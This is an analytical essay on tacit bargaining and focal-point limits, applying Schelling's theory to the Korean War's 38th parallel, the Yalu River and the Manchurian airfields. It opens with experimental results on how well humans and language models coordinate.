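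When told to coordinate, people scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Meta's Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50 with each other, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. The models did about as well as people or slightly better, but models from the same family share much of their design. When the researchers pooled models from different developers, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

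Models and people were worse at matching each other. Mixing answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the human ones lowered the human score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. For example, given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote out an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. Telling the model that it and its partner came from the same city reduced the drop in score to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

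The researchers also tried a game in which the players' interests conflicted. Each of two players assigned every disc on a grid to one player or the other. If they agreed on a disc, its owner got its value, and if not, both players lost a fifth of it. Over ten layouts, pairs of students earned about 51 points between them, and GPT-oss paired with students' recorded choices earned about 61. A simple program that gave every disc to the nearest player earned more with the students, 66 or 76 points depending on which side it played. Two programs that each claimed every disc would have lost 42 points.

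Most of these results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. But even models that coordinate well with each other may predict poorly what a human rival will find obvious. A government that asked one for advice could mistake the model's focal point for the rival's.

### From students to governments

Governments differ from these students in ways that could make coordination easier. In a war they can try more than once and see the results, which most of the experiments did not allow. They also tend to decide in committees. In three experiments, Chartier and Abele (2017, *Groups outperform individuals in tacit coordination by using consensual and disjunctive salience*) found that groups coordinated better than individuals. Sitzia and Zheng found the same for pairs playing as one side in the letter and disc games, mainly when the difference in payoffs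 was small.

The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge. Parravano and Poulsen's students could fail to win £18, but they couldn't lose anything. In a war, both sides might lose far more by failing to find a limit than either would by accepting the other's preferred limit. That should favour coordination, but a similar imbalance didn't in the experiment where the players' interests differed by only ten cents on a $5 prize.

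Governments also know less about each other's interests than most of these players did. In 2019, Isoni and colleagues tested whether this kind of uncertainty helps, since rivals who can't see exactly how much they disagree might pay more attention to the obvious line. They had 118 students play a version of the disc game. When the discs were worth the same and each player had one nearby, the match rate was 80%. When the values were £10 and £11 and everyone knew who would get what, it was 58%. It fell to 52% when players knew only what each disc was worth to themselves, which is closest to the position of a government that knows its own interests well but can only guess at its rival's. These players couldn't use their private knowledge to coordinate, but about two-thirds of those who claimed a single disc still claimed the one worth more to them. When players didn't know even their own values,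 the match rate was still only 64%.

Like Schelling's players, the students had a lot in common, and there is some evidence that culture matters. In the study by Bardsley and colleagues, Dutch players chose among Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. When both players were trying to match, 44% picked Mannheim, the only city that isn't a capital, compared with 17% when they were guessing what someone else had picked. English players choosing among Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome mostly chose Paris, the famous one, in both tasks. But the two groups saw different lists, so the contrast may come from Paris being an option rather than from a cultural difference.

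Jackson and Xing made a more direct comparison in 2014 by having American and Indian players choose among three coloured options. Two options each favoured a different player, and the third split the money equally. With no colour highlighted, players most often chose the equal split. When the experimenters highlighted one of the unequal options, Indian players were more likely than Americans to choose it, while Americans responded more when the equal option was highlighted. Both groups could see which option stood out, but they differed in how readily they accepted it when it was unfair.

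## Lines on the ground: the 38th parallel and the narrow waist of Korea

In the autumn of 1950, the 38th parallel stood out to all the governments involved. It had separated the two Korean states, the war had begun when an army crossed it, and China had warned that it would enter the war if American troops crossed it. American troops crossed it anyway, and within weeks they were fighting the Chinese.

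Another candidate lay further north, where Korea narrows to a waist roughly 100 miles across between Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, and the east-coast port of Wonsan. The only reasonably good road across the mountains there connected the two cities. North of the waist, the peninsula widens towards the Yalu, so an advancing army has to spread itself ever more thinly.

### The American debate about crossing

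Truman asked his advisers about crossing the parallel less than three weeks into the war, while his troops were still retreating. Schnabel describes them as fairly unconcerned about whether crossing was legal, because the Security Council had asked for peace and security to be restored "in the area", which seemed to include the North. They worried more about how China and the Soviet Union would react. By early September, Truman's closest advisers expected the fighting to settle along the parallel and didn't think victory required crossing it.

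The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, called this unrealistic. They wanted to destroy the North Korean army, which might retreat over the line and recover. Slantchev's *Military Threats*, a study of how states use force to coerce each other, quotes a July Pentagon paper that dismissed the parallel as a "geographical artificiality". The paper still described stopping there as the course least likely to provoke the Soviet Union.

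On 27 September, after the Inchon landing, the Joint Chiefs gave MacArthur conditional permission to operate north of the parallel. He could do so as long as no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea and neither country had announced that it would enter or had threatened to oppose him there. His forces were never to cross the Chinese or Soviet border. As a matter of policy, the only ground troops operating near those borders were to be Korean.

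So Washington had a limit in mind, and it was partly a limit of kind because it distinguished Korean troops from foreign ones. But Washington set this limit in an order to General MacArthur and didn't communicate it to Beijing. American officials wanted as little public discussion of the parallel as possible, partly because other members of the United Nations didn't want to vote on it. When MacArthur proposed a dramatic announcement of the crossing, the Joint Chiefs forbade it. George Marshall, the defence secretary, told him privately to "feel unhampered tactically and strategically" about going north. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had tried in mid-September to reassure China through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, but Slantchev thinks the ambassador never passed the message on. The Chinese could easily find out that the Americans were coming north, but could not easily tell where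 they meant to stop.

### Zhou Enlai's warning

South Korean troops crossed the parallel on the east coast on 1 October. Late on 3 October Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Zhou needed a go-between because the United States did not recognise his government.

In the Chinese text of the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops cross the parallel, China cannot sit by and will *guan*, a verb that can mean from concerning oneself with a matter to taking charge of it. The warning was more definite by the time it reached Washington through Panikkar and the British. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that China would send troops if Americans crossed, but not if only South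 Koreans did. Zhou does not spell out either point in the Chinese text, though he speaks of American troops throughout. Panikkar may have filled in what he took Zhou to mean, or the published text may be incomplete.

Zhou told Panikkar that he had already seen reports of the South Korean crossing. Exempting South Koreans suited him, because otherwise China would have had to act immediately or show that it was bluffing. But Washington could also read the exemption as a way out.

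Zhou was less clear about what the Americans would gain by stopping. Panikkar asked whether China wanted the war confined to the south of the parallel or ended altogether, and Zhou answered that the fighting should stop and foreign troops should leave Korea. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while India would need eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

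Officials in Washington had several reasons to doubt the warning. They thought Panikkar was sympathetic to the communists, and only days earlier he had reported that China did not intend to enter the war. A United Nations committee was about to vote on Korea, so Truman suspected the warning was an attempt to blackmail it. Many officials also thought China's best moment to intervene had passed in the summer, when the defenders were holding on around Pusan. Acheson compared the situation to a "poker game" in which the Chinese would have to put more on the table. They had risked nothing so far, he argued, because they could disown a private conversation with an ambassador.

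Some officials took the warning more seriously. Edmund Clubb, a China specialist at the State Department, argued that it was not safe to treat it as a bluff. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) found that even officials who doubted that China would intervene on a large scale were increasingly worried by the signals.

Zhou's warning on 3 October also seems to have met one of the conditions in MacArthur's orders, which barred him from going north if China had threatened to oppose him there. The Joint Chiefs could have treated this as a reason to stop, but they left the orders in force.

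### How the restriction near the border disappeared

On 7 October the United Nations General Assembly recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea, which Washington took as approval. American patrols crossed the parallel the same day, and a full division followed on 9 October. That day, the Joint Chiefs also told MacArthur that if he met major Chinese units in Korea without any announcement from Beijing, he should keep fighting as long as he thought he had a reasonable chance of success.

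The rule about Korean troops near the border lasted about two weeks longer. MacArthur had turned it into a line on the map, and he then moved that line (Schnabel; *Signs of Victory*, a chapter of the same army history, on Korean War Online).

| Date | Where only South Korean ground troops could go |
|---|---|
| 27 September | Areas along the Chinese and Soviet borders, with no exact line |
| 2 October | North of a line from Chongju to Hamhung, a little beyond the waist |
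| 17 October | North of a line from Sonchon to Songjin, in places within 40 miles of Manchuria |
| 24 October | No restriction |

MacArthur had first planned to close off the peninsula at the waist, with one force advancing on Pyongyang and another landing at Wonsan. South Korean troops took Wonsan on 11 October, before the landing force arrived, and Pyongyang fell on 19 October. United Nations forces now held both ends of the waist, but MacArthur had already ordered the advance to continue.

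The Joint Chiefs questioned the order of 24 October. MacArthur replied that the South Koreans were too weak to hold the border area alone, that the September rule had only been "a matter of policy", and that Marshall had since told him to feel unhampered. He added that the whole subject had come up at his meeting with Truman on Wake Island on 15 October, although nobody else there recorded any mention of it. The Joint Chiefs let the order stand.

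At the waist, MacArthur could have pointed to the map to explain why he was stopping. The lines he drew further north had no comparable feature, and one of them lasted only a week. Once past the waist, he resembled Schelling's negotiator who retreats from 50% and can't explain why he would hold at 49%. The next obvious stopping place was the Yalu.

Both governments also distinguished between American and South Korean troops, but they drew the line for American troops in different places. Zhou objected to their going north of the parallel, while Washington at first meant to keep them away from the Yalu. Only Washington had heard where the other side's line was.

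### China enters in secret

American officials found China's intentions hard to read partly because its leaders had not made up their minds. Slantchev reconstructs their decisions from Chinese and Soviet material. Mao Zedong, China's leader, persuaded the Politburo to approve intervention in principle on 5 October and gave mobilisation orders on 8 October. He hesitated when Stalin withdrew a promise of air support. On 12 October the CIA advised that open Chinese intervention was unlikely that year, and on the same day the Politburo postponed its order to cross the Yalu.

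Mao settled the matter on 13 October. In a telegram to Zhou in Moscow (Mao, 1950, *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*), he argued that if China let the enemy reach the Yalu, it would have to tie down its whole north-eastern army guarding the border and would lose control of southern Manchuria's electricity supply. He planned to set up bases in the mountains north of the waist and first attack the South Koreans, whom he thought his army could beat. He would put off attacking the Americans until Soviet aircraft, artillery and tanks arrived, which he expected to take about six months.

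Chinese troops crossed into North Korea in secret from the middle of October. They moved at night and hid by day, and officers had orders to shoot stragglers who might give them away. On the eve of MacArthur's November offensive, American intelligence estimated that there were at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers in North Korea, when there were more than 300,000.

Schelling found China's secrecy puzzling. He thought it had given China a great advantage on the battlefield but undermined deterrence, because an army the Americans couldn't see couldn't deter them. Slantchev answers that China had no air cover, so a large visible force would have been an easy target. To show Washington how serious it was, China would have had to lose much of its army's fighting strength.

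Even the first battles did not make China's aims clear. Chinese troops attacked South Korean units on 25 October and an American cavalry regiment a week later, then withdrew into the mountains. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand* describes officials in Washington and Tokyo wondering whether China wanted a buffer zone along the border, was protecting the power stations on the Yalu, or was only saving face. MacArthur warned against hasty conclusions.

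To test whether openness would have helped, Slantchev used a game model in which sending troops both shows resolve and improves the odds of winning a war. He estimates that in mid-September about 348,000 Chinese and North Korean troops, 66% of the total on both sides, could have faced 180,000 United Nations troops. The model predicts that if China had openly threatened to use them then, the United States would have stayed south of the parallel. By October their share was still about 64%, but in the model China had at most about a one in five chance of deterring the Americans, even if it had revealed its full strength.

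The two shares are nearly the same, so the difference comes mostly from other numbers Slantchev put in. He assumed that by October Washington thought China cared less about Korea, and that backing down would have hurt Truman more politically. Both assumptions are plausible, but the model can't confirm them, and Slantchev says he isn't using Korea to test the model. The change in MacArthur's orders between September and 9 October is better evidence that Washington had become harder to deter.

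### Whether a halt would have kept China out

Slantchev says almost every historian agrees that China would have stayed out if American forces had remained south of the parallel. Scholars who disagree have relied heavily on a telegram dated 2 October, in which Mao apparently told Stalin that China would send troops. According to Slantchev, both the political scientist Thomas Christensen, in a 1992 article, and Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, used it as their main evidence that China had made its decision earlier. Chen put more weight on Mao's revolutionary aims than on ordinary fears for China's security.

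But it seems that Mao never sent this telegram. The only copy is in the Chinese archives. The Soviet archives contain a report from Stalin's ambassador of a very different message, in which Mao declined to intervene because the Politburo was divided. The draft still shows that Mao was seriously considering war before the Americans crossed the parallel, and China had been moving troops into Manchuria since the summer. But the draft doesn't show that the Chinese leadership had decided to intervene. It also dates from the day after South Korean troops crossed the parallel, so it is weak evidence of what Mao would have done if nobody had.

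The waist is a harder case because American troops could reach it only by crossing the line Zhou had named. Christensen argued that a halt there would have come too late. Chinese planners were already considering the area on 4 October, when Zhou (1950), in *Telegram from Zhou Enlai to Ni Zhiliang*, instructed a group of Chinese officers to survey the line from Pyongyang to Wonsan and the mountains to the north. Mao's telegram of 13 October also suggests that a halt would have given him time to build up his forces before attacking the Americans.

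Slantchev cites the historian Farrar, who thought China would have accepted a buffer zone beginning near the 39th parallel, close to the waist. Mao's plan for the first months was cautious and depended on Soviet equipment he did not yet have. A halt at the waist in mid-October probably wouldn't have kept Chinese troops out of Korea, but it might have delayed a major battle with the Americans until the following spring, and the two sides might have found some arrangement in the meantime.

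American leaders discussed a buffer on 21 November, three days before MacArthur's final offensive. The State Department's notes of the meeting, *Situation in Korea* (1950), record that General Collins, the army chief of staff, traced a line along high ground ten to twenty-five miles short of the Yalu. Acheson said it would be very satisfactory if the Chinese agreed to what the Americans intended to do anyway. But Marshall preferred to make political proposals after MacArthur had won, and Washington had discouraged Britain from pressing its own plan for a demilitarised zone.

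Nobody in Beijing could have guessed this line, which started at a small river east of the mouth of the Yalu and wound along the hills. A limit like that has to be announced, and the Americans were still debating whether to do so when their army began attacking towards the line.

### Why the front settled near the parallel

By March 1951 armies had crossed the parallel three times, and the United Nations forces were approaching it again. The argument in Washington resumed, with Acheson now in favour of restraint. According to Korean War Online's *The Crossroads*, he argued that nearly all the allies opposed another general advance and believed the enemy would settle for nothing less than the pre-war position. State Department officials wanted to fight near the parallel, hurting the Chinese enough to make them negotiate without driving them so far back that they would reject the line where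 the fighting ended.

The Joint Chiefs objected that the parallel had no tactical significance. If the United Nations army had to stop there, the enemy could mass troops safely on the other side and would not be obliged to respect the line. The army and air force secretaries wanted to publicly announce a policy of restraint, but the navy secretary thought this would do military harm. Marshall also worried about disclosing American plans. Both departments eventually agreed to avoid mentioning the parallel where they could.

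General Matthew Ridgway, the field commander, chose his position for military reasons. He wanted to destroy enemy forces without outrunning his supplies, and he told MacArthur that the strongest line he could take was Line Kansas, which ran from the junction of the Han and Imjin rivers in the west to Yangyang on the east coast, mostly a little north of the 38th parallel. In the west he dropped a plan to go further because few enemy troops were there to fight.

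He also had good reason not to go much beyond it. MacArthur's headquarters estimated 274,000 Chinese and 198,000 North Korean troops in Korea, with another 478,000 Chinese regulars in Manchuria. Washington had decided in December not to send more forces, and MacArthur himself thought it impractical to clear North Korea under the existing restrictions. The Chinese then tried and failed twice that spring to drive the United Nations army back south.

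At the armistice talks that began in July, the communist side asked for the 38th parallel as the ceasefire line. The United Nations side refused because its troops held good defensive ground north of the parallel in the centre and east, and going back would have meant giving up hills they might have to retake if the fighting resumed. Its negotiators at first asked for a line even further north, arguing that the other side should give up ground in return for an end to American air and naval attacks. In November 1951 the two sides provisionally agreed on the line of contact, where their armies stood. The 1953 armistice used the line of contact at that time, and each side withdrew two kilometres from it. Compared with the 38th parallel, the South lost some territory in the west, including Kaesong, and gained more in the east.

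Schelling thought the 38th parallel was a powerful focus for a stalemate. If it had worked like the river in his puzzle about the commanders, the armies should have tended to stop there, and negotiators looking for a line should have come back to it. Instead, the armies kept crossing it whenever they were strong enough, and the negotiators chose a different line. The balance of forces and Ridgway's search for defensible ground explain where the front settled better than the parallel does.

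The waist was shorter and easier to defend, but part of the reason for not fighting on towards it in 1951 was political. The allies and the State Department thought both sides could accept a return to roughly the pre-war position, and the Chinese and North Koreans specifically asked for the parallel. The parallel seems to have influenced what each side would accept, even though it didn't determine where the soldiers stopped.

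The line of contact was probably also a focal point, as a defender of Schelling could argue, because by late 1951 it was the one line that neither side had to give up ground to accept. But his theory would have fitted a settlement on the parallel just as well, so it can't explain why the negotiators chose one line over the other. The United Nations army's refusal to give up the ground it held can explain that choice.

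## The Yalu River and the Manchurian air bases

MacArthur kept moving the lines for his ground troops, but he had no authority to move the boundary for his airmen. Schnabel and Watson (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the Chiefs' official history, note that the order of 9 October 1950 to fight on against Chinese units in Korea also told him to attack nothing inside China without permission from Washington. American aircraft therefore had to stop at the Yalu and, further east, at the Tumen River, which forms the rest of Korea's northern border. Chinese troops and supplies came south across these rivers, and from November Soviet-built jets flew from airfields behind them. American bombers could reach the airfields but did not attack them during the war.

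### The Korean end of the bridges

On 5 November 1950, after the first battles with Chinese troops, MacArthur ordered his air commander, General George Stratemeyer, to spend two weeks destroying every factory, city and village between the front and the Yalu, along with the Korean ends of the bridges into Manchuria. He excluded the port of Rashin, the Sui-ho dam and the other hydroelectric plants, and he told the air force not to violate the border. So MacArthur accepted the river as a limit, and his quarrel with Washington was about how close to it he could bomb.

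Officials in Washington found out about the first raid, on the bridges at Sinuiju near the mouth of the Yalu, about three and a half hours before the bombers were due to take off. According to Korean War Online, Robert Lovett, the deputy defence secretary, doubted that cutting the bridges was worth the risk of hitting Chinese territory. Dean Rusk, an assistant secretary of state, added that the United States had promised to consult Britain before taking any action that might involve attacks on Manchuria. Stray bombs would also spoil a resolution on Korea that the Americans wanted from the Security Council, and China might invoke its treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union. Truman said he would approve the raid only if MacArthur's forces faced an immediate and serious threat, and MacArthur had not reported one. An hour and twenty minutes before takeoff, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur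 to postpone all bombing within five miles of the Manchurian border.

MacArthur protested that men and equipment were pouring over the bridges and were threatening to destroy his command. He asked that the president see his objection personally. Truman still worried about an accident but gave way. Later the same day the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) authorised MacArthur to bomb targets near the frontier, including Sinuiju and the Korean end of the Yalu bridges, if he still thought this essential to the safety of his forces. They did not allow him to bomb dams or power plants on the river and told him to take extreme care to avoid Manchurian territory and airspace. They warned that China, and even the Soviet Union, might see the destruction of the bridges as an attack on Manchuria.

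The five-mile rule lasted less than a day. The limit was a matter of degree, nobody outside the American government knew about it, and MacArthur could argue that his soldiers would die because of it. He did not make that argument against stopping at the river, and the next day he promised that his aircraft would not cross it.

The limit at the river made the bridges hard to bomb. Twelve road and rail bridges crossed the Yalu and the Tumen, and the two most important, at Sinuiju, were 3,000 feet long with foundations on bedrock. Guns on the Manchurian bank, which the Americans could not attack, forced the bombers above 20,000 feet. The crews could bomb only when they could see the target, so they often had to go elsewhere because of cloud.

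General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the bombers, described the main difficulty in bombing the Yalu bridges to a Senate committee in 1951. The river bends sharply several times just before Sinuiju, so only one straight course to the bridges avoided Manchuria, and it touched the southernmost bend. The Chinese worked this out and put guns all along that course. Enemy fighters also flew level with the bombers on the far side of the river. They then climbed to about 30,000 feet, turned in to attack from ahead just as the bombers were about to release their bombs, and finished the turn back over Manchuria.

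By the end of November the bombers and the navy's carrier aircraft had cut four of the twelve bridges and damaged most of the others. But the Yalu was freezing over, and Chinese engineers were building pontoon bridges. The air force suspended the attacks on 5 December.

Without the border limit, the bombers could have varied their approach and attacked the guns, and they would probably have cut more bridges. But this may not have changed the campaign. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council on 9 November that he doubted the bombing would stop the Chinese from coming, and soon they could walk across the ice. The limit made the raids more dangerous, but it probably wasn't what determined how many Chinese soldiers reached Korea.

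### Hot pursuit

The MiG-15, a fast Soviet-built fighter that American pilots first met on 1 November, was a more lasting problem. Soviet airmen flew some of them, and on 15 November Zhou (1950) reported that Soviet planes in north-east China had shot down 23 American aircraft in twelve days. The MiGs stayed close to the river and flew back across it whenever a fight went badly.

Time's *winter war* quoted a communiqué in which MacArthur accused the communists of massing reserves behind the "privileged sanctuary" of the border. He also listed six occasions on which guns on the Manchurian side had fired at United Nations aircraft. The Chinese had been firing across the river since the middle of August. The border never restricted both sides equally, because the Chinese fired and flew across it while the Americans had orders not to.

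MacArthur asked Washington for instructions on 7 November, though he did not specifically ask to follow the MiGs into Manchuria or to bomb their bases. The Joint Chiefs suggested hot pursuit, letting American fighters chase attacking aircraft six to eight miles into Manchuria. Marshall agreed, and later testified that Acheson and Truman had agreed too. But they wanted to hear from the other governments with troops in Korea before allowing it, so in mid-November Acheson had his ambassadors ask several of them.

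All of them opposed it. One government feared that unilateral American action would support the Soviet claim that the United Nations was only a front for the United States. An American ambassador thought the members of the Atlantic alliance would publicly dissociate themselves from the policy. Johnson (1950), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded that a French diplomat came to the State Department to ask whether Washington was consulting France or merely informing it. Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia there, promised that the United States would give French views full weight. He avoided saying what it would do if those views were unfavourable, though he thought the diplomat had really come to find that out. France confirmed its objections the next day, and the Americans dropped the idea.

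Schelling's theory gives a good reason for rejecting hot pursuit. An eight-mile limit is one of degree, and there is no landmark eight miles into Manchuria. A jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers that distance in 48 seconds, so people on the ground would have had little time to tell a pursuit from a raid on the airfield. But the objections American officials recorded were to the United States acting alone. Nobody seems to have argued that the Chinese would fail to recognise an eight-mile limit, so the decision fits Schelling's theory but is only weak evidence for it.

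### A border that the Joint Chiefs would respect but not guarantee

At the same time, the French were trying to put the border limit in writing. They thought China might have intervened mainly to protect the power stations on the Yalu, which supplied Manchuria. A radio station in Sinuiju had described the Chinese troops as volunteers defending the "Hydroelectric Zone". France proposed that the United Nations declare the Chinese frontier "inviolate" and ask its commander to spare the power stations unless military necessity required otherwise.

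The Joint Chiefs accepted the first proposal, since MacArthur had already promised to leave the power stations alone and "military necessity" could mean almost anything. They called the second "wholly unacceptable" because they believed it would guarantee a sanctuary for attacking aircraft, and they thought American forces might have to operate across the frontier even before the United Nations had voted. Marshall supported them. He wanted to reassure the Chinese, but not to have the United Nations confirm that their aircraft were safe in Manchuria. The State Department accepted the word anyway, and on 10 November the United States and five other countries submitted a resolution containing it to the Security Council. The Soviet Union eventually vetoed it.

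The Joint Chiefs were already observing this limit, but they fought hard against saying so. A promise would have assured the Chinese that the airfields were safe. As long as the Chinese thought the Americans might bomb the airfields, they had a reason to be careful about how they used them. Schelling thought the Soviet government avoided discussing limits for a similar reason.

On 9 November the Joint Chiefs suggested a narrower guarantee, that the United Nations would respect Manchuria's sovereignty and leave the power stations running. If China turned this down, they reasoned, protecting the power stations could not have been its only aim. Acheson suggested exploring in private a demilitarised zone ten miles deep on each side of the border, though he expected China to respond by demanding that all foreign troops leave Korea.

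On 16 November Truman publicly assured China that the United States had never had "any intention to carry hostilities into China". The assurance went further than American policy. A September planning paper, only tentatively approved, provided for air and naval action against China if it intervened, and Acheson's ambassadors were asking about hot pursuit that same week. Even without knowing this, the Chinese had reasons to be sceptical. When Britain sent Beijing its own assurance about the border, Panikkar told the British representative there that it was patronising and that he doubted the Chinese would consider anything short of direct negotiations.

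China's main offensive began nine days after Truman spoke. His statement did not persuade China to limit its war inside Korea, but the Chinese knew from it where the Americans said they would stop. No American leader had said they would stop at the waist of Korea or in the hills south of the Yalu.

### Attacks by mistake

By early November American pilots had mistakenly attacked targets in Manchuria or Siberia at least three times. China complained about the first attacks in August. In a note to the UN Security Council (1950), the United States replied that its pilots had strict orders not to cross the frontier, that it had no evidence any had done so, and that it would welcome an on-the-spot investigation. A few days later the American delegate, Warren Austin, admitted that a plane might have strafed a Chinese airfield by mistake, according to the press report *U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake,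 May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield* (Papers Past). He promised to discipline any pilot who had violated Chinese territory. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, warned that such attacks could lead to a general war.

A more dangerous mistake followed on 8 October, when American aircraft attacked an airfield in Siberia. George (1955) lists the attack among dozens of air incidents in *Case Studies of Actual and Alleged Overflights, 1930-1953*, a study for the US Air Force. According to the State Department's (1950) summary of the American response of 19 October, the United States apologised, offered to pay for the damage, relieved the commander of the air group and took disciplinary action against the two pilots.

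Neither China nor the Soviet Union used these attacks as a reason to widen the war. They may not have wanted a bigger war then, but the simplicity of the limit probably helped. An airfield in Siberia was clearly off limits, so Washington could admit the breach without reopening the question of where the line was. Punishing its own officers also gave Moscow better evidence than a denial would have that the order still stood. If American pilots had been allowed to go eight miles into Manchuria, every incident would have started an argument about distance and who had attacked first.

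Some breaches were deliberate. Later in the war, American fighter pilots sometimes crossed the Yalu in secret to hunt MiGs, against their standing orders, and some of their commanders knowingly let them. Washington had given up hot pursuit as a policy but did not entirely prevent it. The limit that held was narrower than the one in the orders, since the fighters that crossed were not preparing for a bombing campaign against the airfields.

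### Restrictions that Washington lifted

The Americans had other restrictions near the border, and most of them did not last.

| Restriction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| No bombing within five miles of Manchuria | Part of one day, 6 November 1950 |
| No air attacks on Rashin | September 1950 to August 1951 |
| No attacks on the Sui-ho power plant | November 1950 or earlier to June 1952 |
| No operations within 12 miles of Soviet territory | From July 1951 or earlier; still in force in June 1952 |
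| No attacks on Manchuria | The whole war |

Rashin was a port with large rail yards on the north-east coast of Korea, nineteen miles from the Soviet border. The air force bombed it once in 1950, the State Department objected, and the Joint Chiefs stopped further attacks. MacArthur agreed at the time, but by February 1951 he wanted to bomb it again, calling it the last major strategic target in North Korea. Korean War Online's *The United Nations Strike Back* gives the Joint Chiefs' reasons for refusing. American bombers might stray over the border, meet Soviet fighters or sink Soviet ships in the harbour. The railway south from Rashin was also incomplete, and the enemy could move its depots a few miles north to Soviet territory.

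Most of these reasons still applied that summer, when Ridgway, who had replaced MacArthur in April, made much the same request (*The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs*, 1951). He reported stockpiles, oil storage and signs of secret shipping to other ports. When the Joint Chiefs asked for his plans, he proposed ordinary bomber raids instead of a major strike. Truman approved on 10 August. The crews had to be able to see the target, every unit needed a briefing on the Soviet and Manchurian borders, and the command was to give the raids no unusual publicity. Ridgway's evidence may have been better than MacArthur's, but Washington probably also trusted him more to stay within his instructions.

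Policy on the power stations followed a similar course. In December 1950 the Joint Chiefs asked MacArthur about destroying them if the Chinese drove south of the 38th parallel. He replied that they no longer had any military significance and that Washington had widely publicised its decision to spare them as evidence of peaceful intent, so bombing them would be a political act. When Stratemeyer asked for permission to bomb them two months later, the Joint Chiefs used MacArthur's argument to refuse.

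From July 1951 the field commander was allowed to attack any of the power stations except Sui-ho, which was on the Yalu. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Joint Chiefs asked two State Department officials on 18 June 1952 whether they would mind if General Mark Clark, who had replaced Ridgway, included Sui-ho in a series of raids. The officials said they probably would not, and Truman approved the change the next day. American aircraft bombed Sui-ho and four other plants on 23 June. The Joint Chiefs had reminded Clark that he still could not attack Manchuria or Soviet territory.

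So Washington could increase the pressure on the enemy several times without crossing the border. American aircraft were generally allowed to bomb North Korea, and ending the exceptions for Rashin and Sui-ho made that rule more uniform. A government that gives up one restriction after another might lead its enemy to expect the rest to go too, like Schelling's retreating negotiator. But both targets were on the Korean side of the river, so the river was still an obvious place to stop.

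The 12-mile rule is harder for Schelling to explain, since it was a limit of degree and it lasted. George mentions that the Soviet Union claimed territorial waters twelve miles wide, so the Americans may have borrowed a number that already stood out to the Soviets. The rule also did little to restrict the Americans, because even Rashin was seven miles outside the forbidden zone.

### What would have ended American restraint

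American officials were willing to spare the Manchurian airfields only conditionally. In January 1951, before a visit by René Pleven, the French prime minister, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs recommended telling him that the United States would try to keep the fighting in Korea, but would bomb the Manchurian bases if large air attacks on its troops came from them. Truman told Pleven more or less that.

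By April the Joint Chiefs wanted the authority in advance. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Nitze)* (Nitze, 1951) records a meeting on 6 April at which Bradley told British representatives that there were about 800 aircraft on some 90 airfields in North Korea, Manchuria and north China. He read out a draft directive that the Joint Chiefs would issue if they decided that a major air attack had taken place. Sir Oliver Franks, the British ambassador, said that his government would want ministers to make a decision this serious, and would like to warn the enemy first. Admiral Sherman, the head of the US Navy, thought there would be no time for a warning after an attack and asked whether they could give one beforehand.

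Truman and the two departments approved the authority on 6 or 7 April. The Joint Chiefs did not tell MacArthur about it before Truman dismissed him a few days later.

The British were unhappy that the Americans had decided before hearing their views. The State Department's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions* (1951) records American officials arguing about this on 18 April. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, called the British "the main obstacle". He said the British could withstand losing a brigade in Korea, but the United States could not withstand losing nine divisions. Bradley thought he could get a decision in Washington within thirty minutes and a British answer in about an hour. He was willing to try, but not to wait a day. Collins said the Americans would have to act even if the answer was no. Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, reminded him that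 they might then lose the use of British bases in a general war.

In a personal message to the British foreign secretary, the National Archives' *Text of Personal Message of 1st May*, Acheson argued that consulting other governments after an attack could take hours or even days while the troops were in grave danger. Washington therefore had to keep the right to decide. Although the allies had stopped hot pursuit, which was useful but not urgent, they could not count on stopping a reprisal that the Americans thought their army needed to survive.

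These plans are some of the best evidence that American restraint depended on the enemy's conduct. Washington would leave the Manchurian airfields alone as long as the aircraft on them did not attack its army in force. For this to work as a tacit bargain, the Chinese and Soviet governments had to understand the condition. The Americans explained it to their allies but were still discussing on 6 April whether and when to warn the enemy. Beijing could have guessed the condition, since MacArthur had complained loudly about the sanctuary.

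The condition was also vague. Lord Tedder, who headed the British military mission in Washington, thought the test should be how much damage an attack did, and that attacks often look worse at the time than they turn out to be. At the later meeting, Vandenberg in effect replied that 800 aircraft could do heavy damage in four or five days, so there would be no time to wait and see how bad an attack was. Unlike "no bombing across the Yalu", which is a limit of kind, "no major air attack" is a limit of degree. A Chinese commander could have ordered a raid he thought tolerable and found that Washington counted it as the start of a much larger war.

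The worry had grown by the last winter of the war. Clark (1953), in *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*, estimated on 9 February that the enemy could send about 1,265 aircraft in a first attack. He most feared a smaller surprise raid at night or dawn, in which a few jet bombers would trap his best fighters on the ground and a second wave would destroy them. He therefore wrote that he needed to hit the Manchurian bases before such an offensive began, and asked for authority to attack them whenever he judged that enemy air operations threatened his forces.

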